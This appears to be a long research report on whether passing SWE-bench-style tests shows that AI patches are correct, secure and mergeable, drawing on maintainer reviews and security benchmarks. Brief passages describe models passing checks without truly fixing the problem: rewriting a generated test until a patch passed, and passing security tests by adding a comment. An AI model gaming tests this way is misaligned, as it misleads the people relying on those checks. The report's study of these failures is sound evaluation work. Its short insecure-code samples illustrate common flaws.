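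Li and colleagues checked whether their tests rejected correct patches. Two of them read 66 of the 329 rejected patches and judged every one invalid, though elsewhere the paper mentions one ambiguous case. If none of the 66 was correct, the true share of unfair rejections is probably below about 5%. That is the best evidence for either method, but the two judges had also designed the tests and could see the gold patch as they worked. In the earlier PatchDiff study, the researchers could not reach a verdict on two-thirds of the patches they inspected.

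### Sorting 82,579 patches

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often generated tests accept correct patches, using 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. A model writes tests for the issue, and the harness runs them on the original code, the gold patch and a large collection of patches from other models. The collection has 27,749 patches that passed the official tests and 54,830 that failed them, or about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task.

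SWT-Bench accepts tests that fail on the original code and pass with the gold patch. Lu and colleagues also require the tests to accept every correct patch in the collection and reject every incorrect one.

| Model | Reproduces the bug | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Meets all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
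| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The best setup, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, reproduced the bug on 59.29% of tasks and met all three conditions on 57 tasks (9.21%). Its lead over the two Claude models is not statistically significant.

The 9.21% understates how well the tests judge individual patches, because one mistake among some 133 patches fails the task. If a model's tests classified each patch correctly 99.5% of the time, and the errors were independent, they would still get a whole task right only about half the time. The acceptance rate is more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only half of the correct patches, so a developer who used them as a filter would remove most of the bad patches but also half of the good ones.

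Something similar happened in older program-repair research. Wu and colleagues describe one comparison across ten repair tools in which a tool's top-ranked fix for a bug was correct in 176 cases without a filter called PATCH-SIM and in 127 with it.

These models had to write tests for the issue without relying on the gold patch, so their tests are probably less reliable than SWE-ABS's. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks where several models reproduced the bug consistently, which left the harder ones. "Right" and "wrong" here mean only that a patch passed or failed the official tests.

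Those labels can be unfair. In Caddy's task 4774, the web server fails to start if a setting for its network addresses lists more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignores the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepts a patch labelled wrong. It also requires an error if the setting is empty, so it rejects a patch labelled right. The issue mentions neither requirement. Requiring the error is clearly a fault in the model's test, but checking the order may well be a fault in the official tests.

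To reduce this problem, the team had a language model audit the official tests before choosing tasks, then reviewed the results by hand. At the chosen threshold, 461 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and 278 of the 300 in Multilingual passed the audit. The audit rejected 37% of Pro, slightly more than the 27% to 34% that OpenAI judged broken in its two reviews.

### When tests guide the repair

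Coding agents also write tests while they work, to check a fix or choose between several. These tests can change which patches the model writes, so the argument that adding tests can only shrink the set of passing patches doesn't apply.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) covers 449 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's withheld tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 such patches (33.0%) failed.

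The models had not yet seen the generated tests when they wrote those patches. Ahmed and colleagues next let each model revise the patches that had failed a generated test, or the test itself, up to 15 times until the patch passed. For each model, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the withheld tests. These were harder cases to begin with, so a higher failure rate was likely. Still, Claude's net gain from the whole exercise was five tasks.

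The issue in django-12308 is that Django's admin pages show stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes. The generated test checks one simple value. The revised patch converts that value correctly but shows an empty placeholder for any value that can't be converted. The withheld test requires the original value to appear instead.

Hiding the generated test and telling the model only whether it had passed did not solve the problem. Under that rule, 13 of Claude's 18 patches failed the withheld tests. Showing the model the benchmark's real tests for the issue was not quite enough either, since 13 of the 223 Claude patches that passed them broke something else in the project.

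The quality of tests evidently matters more than their number. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) compared how often GPT-5-mini solved the same tasks with and without generated tests. It sorted the tests by how closely their pass/fail results on altered gold patches matched those of the developers' tests. "Rigorous" tests raised the share of tasks solved from 67.3% to 75.8%. "Lax" tests, which reproduce the bug but accept many wrong fixes, left it unchanged at 69.5%. Tests that rejected the gold patch lowered it from 44.5% to 40.9%.

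In sympy-21612, SymPy leaves out brackets when it prints certain fractions, which changes their value. A lax test checks only that the output differs from the known wrong text, so it accepts a patch that simplifies the fraction before printing and leaves the faulty code unchanged. The rigorous test compares the exact output for two expressions, and that patch fails. But a test of exact output could also reject a correct fix that printed a harmless extra pair of brackets.

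Checking a model's fix with a test written by the same model is risky, because a model that misreads the issue can put the same mistake into both. When GPT-5-mini wrote the fix and the test together, both were wrong on 19.9% of tasks, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were unrelated.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* reduces this problem by having the model write a test before attempting a fix. The model then creates faulty versions of its fix and strengthens the test until it catches them, much as SWE-ABS does with the gold patch. GPT-5-mini solved 69.4% of the tasks this way, eight percentage points more than with the usual approach of writing the fix and test together.

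## 2025 to 2026: what maintainers say about patches that pass

PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS judged patches by how the repaired program behaves. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, also care whether the code is readable, documented and in the project's style. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has published two studies of how often patches that pass the tests would also satisfy a human reviewer.

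### Eighteen tasks from two projects

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 of the tasks and judged none ready to merge, including the 4 that had passed the tests.

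One of the 4 patches that passed the developers' tests had a fault in its core functionality. All 4 lacked adequate tests of their own, 3 had missing or poor documentation, and 3 had formatting errors or similar problems. The 11 patches that failed the developers' tests had these other faults about as often, so passing did little to predict the quality of the rest of the work.

In one stdlib task, the model had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in two. METR considered the result equivalent to the developers' function, but it was longer, ignored a helper function that the project already had, and checked its inputs needlessly. METR estimated that a person could make the pull request mergeable in 15 minutes, compared with an average of 26 minutes for the 4 passing patches. But 4 patches are a very small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain either project.

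### Four maintainers and 296 patches

The March 2026 study was larger and used real maintainers. The Decoder names its researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of pytest and one of the documentation generator Sphinx. The maintainers earned an hourly rate, plus a bonus if their peers thought highly of their reviews.

The study covers 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 AI patches that the maintainers reviewed, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to check whether the tests reject good patches. For the main results, METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every failing patch.

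Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. For each patch, a maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. The maintainers may have guessed in some cases, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style.

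Several of the rules favoured the models. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had counted against every passing patch in 2025, and deleted debugging files the models left behind. It also told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, which could have made them more trusting.

Each maintainer saw the same issue several times with different patches and might have become stricter or more lenient, but METR found no sign of either.

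### When reviewers reject work that was merged

Maintainers disagree with each other, and one maintainer may judge the same code differently on another day. To measure this, METR also had maintainers review 47 gold patches, a random half of those for the 95 tasks. The projects had merged all of these patches years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them.

Most of the rejected human patches were close to mergeable. The maintainers rated about 85% of the gold patches as at least 80% of the way there, so much of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches.

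METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the rate for the human patches:

corrected acceptance = raw acceptance / 0.68.

A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% therefore gets a corrected score of 50%. The test score needs no such adjustment because every gold patch passes the tests.

This correction is reasonable if maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad patches, the corrected score is too high. It could also be too low, because a maintainer might recognise a gold patch that is already in the project and be more inclined to accept it, which would raise the 68%.

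The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

### About half of the passing patches

On average, the corrected acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The gap was 34.9 points before the correction. If the human baseline were 55% instead of 68%, the corrected gap would be about 18 points, and if it were 80%, the gap would be about 30. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists.

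The models passed about 56% of the 95 tasks on average. Subtracting the 24.2-point gap leaves about 32%, so maintainers would reject roughly 43% of the passing patches after the correction. Without the correction, they rejected a little over 60%. METR's summary that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches refers to the corrected figure.

METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Even by this more lenient standard, the models' success rate was 23.8 points below the test score before any correction.

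The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect either the project's standards or that person's. Pass rates on the 95 tasks were close to those on all 500, which suggests the 95 were not unusually easy or hard. But the three projects did not include Django or SymPy, whose maintainers may be more or less demanding.

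METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Passing patches | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
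| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are rough because the task lengths come from the broad bands in OpenAI's 2024 review and few of the tasks are long. METR is confident in the large overall difference between the last two columns but not in the finer comparisons.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

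- Core functionality: the patch does not properly fix the issue, or the fix has bugs.
- Damage to other code: the patch breaks something unrelated.
- Code quality: the code is too long, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

Only the first two count toward f, the share of passing patches that are wrong. A clumsy patch that fixes the bug solves the task as SWE-bench defines it, even if no maintainer would accept it. METR's "half" therefore can't be used as f in the formula for the true rate. It also doesn't contradict the PatchDiff study's estimate that about 11% of passing patches on Verified were wrong, because the maintainers had more grounds for rejection.

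The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests and still failed on core functionality. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher, but it passed the tests on many tasks that earlier models had failed, and maintainers rejected those patches only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

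Models made progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 that the acceptance rate hardly reflects. A working patch in poor style is more useful to a maintainer than a broken one, but both count as rejections.

### Did the models improve more slowly?

The corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. METR calls this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the trend rests on only five models. Without GPT-5, the one model that did not set a record on release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

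The difference also has an arithmetical explanation. METR's results with and without the correction together imply that the test score rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted a constant 57% of passing patches, their score would have risen by only 16 points a year, or 12 points slower. The observed difference is smaller, at 9.6 points. So even if the trend is real, it doesn't show that passing patches were getting worse, and it is consistent with a slight improvement.

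### One attempt and no reply

METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments. Human contributors to these projects normally revise their work after review, and the gold patches were the finished versions. The comparison with human patches helps measure how strict the reviewers were, but it is weak evidence of whether models write worse code than people under equal conditions.

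The review also differed from ordinary practice. Projects usually run automated checks, including formatting checks, on every pull request, but METR couldn't run these on such old versions of the code. The issues themselves were years old. All the patches came from one scaffold and one benchmark, and Epoch AI's scores tended to be lower than those the models' developers reported. METR adds that maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes more of the code they review.

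METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the objections, since the models weren't working to each project's review standards. That seems plausible for formatting and documentation. But in the 2025 study, the prompt told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to run the project's formatting checks and test its work thoroughly, and most of the passing patches still had formatting problems and none had adequate tests. Newer models follow instructions better, so this result from 4 patches doesn't settle whether prompting would help them. Prompting is less likely to fix failures in core functionality, because a model that has misunderstood a bug has no indication that it should do anything differently.

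A benchmark can overstate how useful models are and still rank them correctly. METR says people can still use benchmarks to compare models, and its own results partly support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the fewest tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most, and the time horizons based on maintainers' decisions also put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first. But GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and ties for last by the maintainer-based time horizons. Those estimates are noisy, but GPT-5's lead of one passing patch over Claude Opus 4 was no reason to expect maintainers to prefer its work.

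### One issue in 27, or 59% of tasks

To check for false rejections, METR used 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers would have merged a failing patch for only one of those issues, or 3.7%. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had audited 138 Verified tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, and most of those faults could make the tests reject correct work.

Much of the difference comes from how each group chose its sample. OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, which are more likely to be faulty. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check rather than a random draw, and several of its models were weaker than o3. Weaker models fail more of the sound tasks, so faulty tests account for a smaller share of their failures.

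The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted patches that the tests had rejected but a maintainer would merge. The Pylint task that requires a function called `get_annotation` is faulty in OpenAI's audit whatever a model submits. In METR's check, it would count only if the model had written a patch without that name and the maintainer had accepted it. If the maintainer had turned down a correct patch because it was untidy, METR would have counted it as rightly rejected.

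A rough calculation gives the size of these differences. OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of Verified. A model that passes 56% of the benchmark fails 220 tasks, and if it fails all 82 faulty ones, they make up 37% of its failures. The same share of METR's 27 issues would be about 10. The maintainers accepted just under 40% of the passing AI patches before the correction. If half of the patches for those 10 issues were correct, which is only a guess, the maintainers would accept about 2 of the 5 at that rate.

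METR found 1, which is well within the range of chance, so the two results are compatible if faulty tasks are about as common in METR's three projects as in the rest of Verified. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of Verified tasks are flawed. That is a share of tasks, so it should be compared with OpenAI's 16.4% rather than METR's 3.7%.

METR's figure of one case in 27 is too uncertain to show that false rejections are rare, since it is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. METR's main result hardly changed when it allowed for false rejections at the rate it had observed, but at 19% the corrected gap of 24 points would shrink to about 12.

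### Evidence from newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was several months old when METR published the study. As of 16 November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates, included no repeat of the study with newer models.

The closest parallel is Senior SWE-Bench, a Snorkel AI benchmark that scores the same patches with and without a code quality standard. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks, but on only 34.7% did it also meet the quality standard. Those percentages correspond to 59 and 33 of 95 tasks, so about 44% of the patches that passed the tests fell short on quality.

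That is close to METR's corrected figure of 43%, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the tasks are different and the judges were two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rather than maintainers. The result does suggest that the gap between working code and good code still existed in the summer of 2026. Other benchmarks take their standards more directly from maintainers. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns demands from real code reviews into tests, and the maintainers who wrote the tasks for Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects.

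Some maintainers have noticed AI patches improving. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. He writes that over the past year, AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. This is one person's impression of one project, and the contributors may also have learned to use the tools better.

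Public merge records provide far more data than METR's four maintainers could, but they are hard to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' fixes for slow software, found overall merge rates of 41% for agents and 80% for people. But people often merged their own work without anyone's approval. When only merges by somebody other than the author are counted, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people.

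A merged patch doesn't necessarily work. *Merged, Not Measured* reran 30 merged patches that agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 gave the expected improvement on the main workload, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Of the 28 patches whose tests could be checked against the old code, 17 came with tests that the old code also passed.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used a 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and five model upgrades in Claude Code to test whether developers get more done with models that score higher on coding benchmarks. Benchmark gains of 5 to 18 points came with no detectable increase in the work that developers kept.

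## Defects that functional tests do not look for

Most of the wrong patches in the audits gave a wrong result for some input, so better functional tests, which check a program's results, would have caught them. Such tests can miss other defects, because code can return the right result and still be insecure, far too slow, or too tangled to extend.

Some recent work measures such defects directly. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that runs security tests as well as functional ones. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tracked how a program changes as an agent keeps extending it. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl et al., 2026) examined the quality and speed of patches that had passed SWE-bench Lite.

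| Defect | Why the usual tests miss it | What would detect it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result on an untested input | They try only a few inputs | More varied tests | *SWE-ABS* rejected 19.8% of passing patches, some perhaps unfairly |
| Incomplete fix | They check only part of the request | Tests for every part of the request | 6 of the 22 patches that the PatchDiff study judged wrong |
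| Regression elsewhere | The harness runs only some of the test files | The project's whole test suite | 7.8% of 877 passing patches failed other developer tests |
| Security flaw | They use ordinary input, not an attacker's | Tests that attack the program, expert review | Zhao and colleagues: 57.0% of patches worked, 11.8% were also secure |
| Slow or wasteful code | Inputs are small and nobody times them | Timing on realistic workloads | Sun and colleagues: tiny differences between models, on small tests only |
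| Concurrency and failure handling | Calls run one at a time and nothing breaks | Overlapping calls, deliberate failures | Thin, with no reliable rate |
| Poor maintainability | They see what the code does, not how | Maintainers' review, later changes to the code | METR's maintainers; Orlanski and colleagues: complexity became more concentrated in 77% of runs |

### Two pass rates for the same task

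Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench), describe a Java application that imports data from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 had to write the class that reads the archive, whose entries are in YAML, a text format for data. The whole vulnerability is in how it called the YAML reader:

```java
new Yaml().load(text)                        // Kimi K3
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)   // safe
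```

The default and safe YAML readers handle an ordinary file the same way. But a YAML file can name a Java class, and the default reader will create an object of that class, which may let whoever wrote the file run code on the server. Kimi K3's version used the default reader, and it passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. None of the 33 checks the model wrote itself included a malicious file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe reader.

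SusVibes is named after "vibe coding", in which people accept a model's code without reading it closely. Each of its 186 tasks starts from a change that fixed a vulnerability in a Python project. Zhao and colleagues take the version before the fix, have an AI agent delete the feature that contained the vulnerability, and have another agent write a request for that feature without mentioning the vulnerability. The project's existing tests check that the feature works, and the tests that came with the fix check that it is secure. The developers' old code must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, while their repaired code must pass both. People also checked the security tests and rewrote any that were tied to one implementation.

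In one task, the model has to write Django's `verify_password()` function. If an account has no usable password, the secure version does fake work so that the response takes the usual time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately for these accounts. Users could still log in, so the functional tests passed, but an attacker could work out from the response times which usernames exist. Augustin had considered the same danger before proposing an early return in the Django login task.

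*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025; first called SecureAgentBench) sets each task at the point in a project's history when a developer introduced a vulnerability. The model gets a request based on what that developer was working on. The 105 tasks are in C and C++ and concern memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Each comes with a program that triggers the original vulnerability, and the scanning tool Semgrep looks for new ones.

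Endor Labs, a security company, runs a 200-task version of SusVibes on new models. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, gives the September results for Claude Fable 5.1 in the last row of this table:

| Benchmark | Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
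| SusVibes | SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 51% |
| LSCBench | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| SusVibes (Endor Labs) | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The "secure" column counts only patches that also work, since a patch that does nothing would pass every security test.

These figures don't show whether models write more or less secure code than people. SusVibes and SecureVibeBench include a feature only if an earlier version of it had a vulnerability, so the developers' original code scores zero for security by design. The same developers also wrote plenty of code without such flaws, which the benchmarks leave out.

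### People and models on ordinary issues

In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) compared people and models on the same ordinary tasks. They used over 21,000 SWE-bench issues, most from a training set that doesn't count towards scores. Three static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code, scanned each project before and after the patch. Sajadi and colleagues kept new warnings only in files where at least two tools had found something. One researcher then inspected each remaining warning.

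| Patches by | Issues | New warnings | Left after the two-tool rule | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 1,440 | 185 | 135 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 1,398 | 17 | 12 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,294 | 1,057 | 54 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 71 | 6 | 3 |
| Developers | 2,294 | – | 3 | 2 |

Llama 3.3 and the developers triggered almost the same number of warnings, but Llama 3.3 had 11 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities. Raw warning counts would not have shown this difference. They would also have made SWE-agent look alarming, although only 4 of its 1,057 warnings were confirmed.

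OpenHands's patches had the most confirmed vulnerabilities on the 2,294 standard tasks, at 44, but 35 of them came from three issues. For one Django issue, OpenHands bypassed the framework's own database code and wrote raw SQL that inserted column names straight into the query. This can allow SQL injection, which Django's code normally protects against.

Even Llama 3.3's vulnerabilities affect only 131 issues, or 0.6%, whereas in SusVibes about four in five of Claude 4 Sonnet's working patches were insecure. The rates probably differ mainly because most SWE-bench issues have little to do with security. The scanning tools also detect only certain patterns, and would be unlikely to flag the missing delay in `verify_password()`. The 0.6% can't serve as f, the share of passing patches that are wrong, because the study covers failing patches too.

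Chen and colleagues also found that Semgrep's warnings were poor evidence of vulnerabilities. They read 120 pieces of code that Semgrep had flagged in SecureVibeBench and judged half of them harmless, 39% risky only under certain conditions, and 11% clearly vulnerable. When they compared the flagged patches with the developers' own patches instead of with the old code, about half were no longer flagged. But the benchmark's main result doesn't depend much on Semgrep. If every working patch that only Semgrep flagged were safe, the average secure rate would rise from 11.6% to 16.5%.

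### If the request had mentioned security

Models may write insecure code on LSCBench because its requests never mention security. To test this, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every request telling the model to make the code secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's secure rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its functional pass rate fell by only 1.5 points. The secure rate rose by 16 to 17 points for two other models, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

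At least for the stronger models, much of the problem was that nobody had asked them for secure code. Even when asked, they failed to produce working, secure code on more than half of the tasks.

Reminders helped less on SusVibes, where the standard prompt already includes one. When Zhao and colleagues also told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid in each task, its secure rate rose from 11.8% to 15.1% and its functional pass rate fell slightly, to 55.4%. When the model instead had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, its secure rate was 14.5%, but its functional pass rate dropped to 50.0% because it broke some features it would otherwise have got right.

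How often models write secure code depends heavily on the type of flaw they have to avoid. On LSCBench, the six models together produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the protection is usually a check next to the code that needs it. They did so in only 0.7% of attempts at tasks where the flaw is exposing private information. Wu and colleagues explain that the privacy tasks require the model to work out a policy the request doesn't state, such as which data to withhold from a response.

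Some of those failures may be unfair to the models. If neither the request nor the project shows that a piece of data is private, a hidden test that requires the program to withhold it has the same fault as the SWE-bench tests that check unstated behaviour. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports that Endor Labs found some SusVibes security tests overly strict and leaves those tasks out of its scores (about 21 of 200, judging from its percentages). Many of the tests that Wu and colleagues inherited searched the source code for certain text, so a model could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. Security experts had to rewrite these tests to attack the running program.

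The lack of an explicit security requirement is a weak excuse for a login system that leaks usernames. People who request a login feature expect it to keep attackers out, and many wouldn't know which attacks to list.

### Slow code and small tests

This invented function removes duplicates from a list:

```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
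            result.append(item)
    return result
```

A function that checks each new item in a list against all the earlier ones would pass a test with five items, but with 100,000 different items it makes about 5 billion comparisons. Keeping a set of the items already seen would reduce this to 100,000 quick lookups. But a Python set can't hold every kind of object, so the slow version may be the right choice for short lists of mixed data. The request would need to include the expected length of the lists.

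Benchmarks such as GSO time code on realistic workloads, but their tasks are requests for faster code. There is much less evidence about how patches for ordinary bugs affect speed, and the best comes from a study Sun and colleagues published in July 2026. They ran an older and a newer model from each of two families on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using SWE-agent with a spending limit of $0.50 per task. The number of tasks solved rose from 108 with Claude Sonnet 4 to 133 with Claude Opus 4.6, and from 79 with DeepSeek R1 to 133 with DeepSeek V3.2.

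Sun and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests five times on each passing patch and recorded processor time and peak memory. They compared the two Claude models only on the 71 tasks both had solved, and the two DeepSeek models on 56. Across all the tasks each model solved, the tests took an average of 17.9 seconds with Sonnet 4's patches and 10.2 with Opus 4.6's, which makes the newer model look much better. On the 71 shared tasks, however, the typical difference was about 0.05 seconds, or 0.7%, in favour of Sonnet 4.

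Opus 4.6's patches also used about 2% more memory than Sonnet 4's, and V3.2's used 0.2% more than R1's, but Sun and colleagues warn that these differences are close to the normal variation between runs. Tests written to check a bug fix seldom use much data, so the `unique` function above would look fast in them.

### Two customers, one seat

Concurrency means that a program does several things at once. The following invented function sells theatre tickets:

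```python
def reserve(show):
    if show.seats_left > 0:
        show.seats_left -= 1
        return True
    return False
```

On a busy website, two customers can call a ticket-selling function at nearly the same moment. If one seat is left and both calls check the number of seats before either one reduces it, both customers get a ticket for that seat. A lock that lets only one call through at a time would prevent this. An ordinary test makes one call after another, such as selling the last seat and then trying to sell another, so it passes with or without the lock.

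Failure handling has a similar problem, because tests mostly run when nothing is going wrong:

```python
def save_settings(path, settings):
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        json.dump(settings, f)
```

If a function saves settings by opening the existing file in a mode that empties it, saving and reloading the settings works, but if the program crashes before it finishes writing, the user loses the old settings as well as the new ones. Writing to a temporary file and then replacing the original with it would be safer. A test would have to interrupt the function partway through writing to catch the fault.

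There is very little evidence on how often passing patches contain such defects. Security experts read 20 failed LSCBench attempts by each of the six models and reported that deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, were among the typical faults of Qwen3.8-Max. They also mentioned code that slows down sharply on larger inputs. They gave no counts, and none of the attempts they read had passed.

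SlopCodeBench has separate tests for how a program behaves when something goes wrong. On average, agents passed 80.1% of these at the start of a problem and 62.2% by the end, while the pass rate on the broader functionality tests fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. Error handling seems to get worse faster than other behaviour as a program grows, though the later stages may contain harder error cases. Even a program that handles bad input correctly can lose data in a crash, and nobody seems to have measured how many patches that pass SWE-bench would fail under overlapping calls or a full disk.

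### Code that gets harder to extend

One SlopCodeBench problem is a tool for searching source code. It starts with Python files, adds JavaScript and C++, then more advanced searches and automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent could handle the second stage like this (the code is an illustration):

```python
if path.endswith(".py"):
    matches = search_python(text, rule)
elif path.endswith(".js"):
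    matches = search_javascript(text, rule)
elif path.endswith(".cpp"):
    matches = search_cpp(text, rule)
```

All the tests for that stage could pass. But if the automatic fixes then get a similar chain of their own, each new language means changing every chain, and it's easy to miss one. A single table listing the tools for each language would need only one new entry.

The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent gets new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the conversation that produced it. Orlanski and colleagues left the internal design entirely to the agent, so it has to live with its own decisions. Their measure of structural erosion starts by giving each function f a weight:

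mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where CC is cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of branches plus one) and SLOC is the number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is over 10.

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 30 and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 30 × 10 = 300, and the small ones have 3 × 4 = 12 each, for a total of 120. Erosion is 300/420, or 71%. Splitting the large function into six simple ones would reduce erosion to zero, even if the logic stayed the same and was no easier to follow. The measure can therefore be misleading for a single program, but it's still useful for tracking a trend.

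Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. None of the 15 models passed every test for any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages.

Human-written code also gets worse over time, but Orlanski and colleagues found that 473 open-source Python projects deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts than the agents' code. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. That last figure probably overstates the difference somewhat, because the researchers wrote many of the verbosity patterns to catch habits they had seen in agents' code. The agents' programs were also new, while many of the projects had presumably been through years of review. The difference in how the code changed over time is therefore more convincing than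 these two ratios.

Prompts that stressed quality made the first version of the code cleaner, cutting verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without them. The prompts also raised costs by 12% and slightly lowered correctness.

Sun and colleagues measured maintainability after a single fix. They used CodeQL, which reports known types of problem in code, and CodeScene, which scores how healthy a file's structure is. Most patches changed neither result. The table shows how many made things worse:

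| Passing patches | More CodeQL warnings than before | Lower CodeScene score |
|---|---|---|
| The four models | 5.3–14.8% | 15.8–26.3% |
| Gold patches for the same tasks | 50.5% | 19.6% |

The developers' gold patches did far worse on CodeQL warnings than any model's patches, but a warning is not necessarily a defect. Without the gold patches for comparison, the models' 5–15% could be mistaken for the rate at which AI harms a codebase. Some of the warnings are not new, because CodeQL can count an existing problem as removed and added again when a patch moves the surrounding code. The CodeScene results show a smaller gap between developers and models and give little reason to prefer either.

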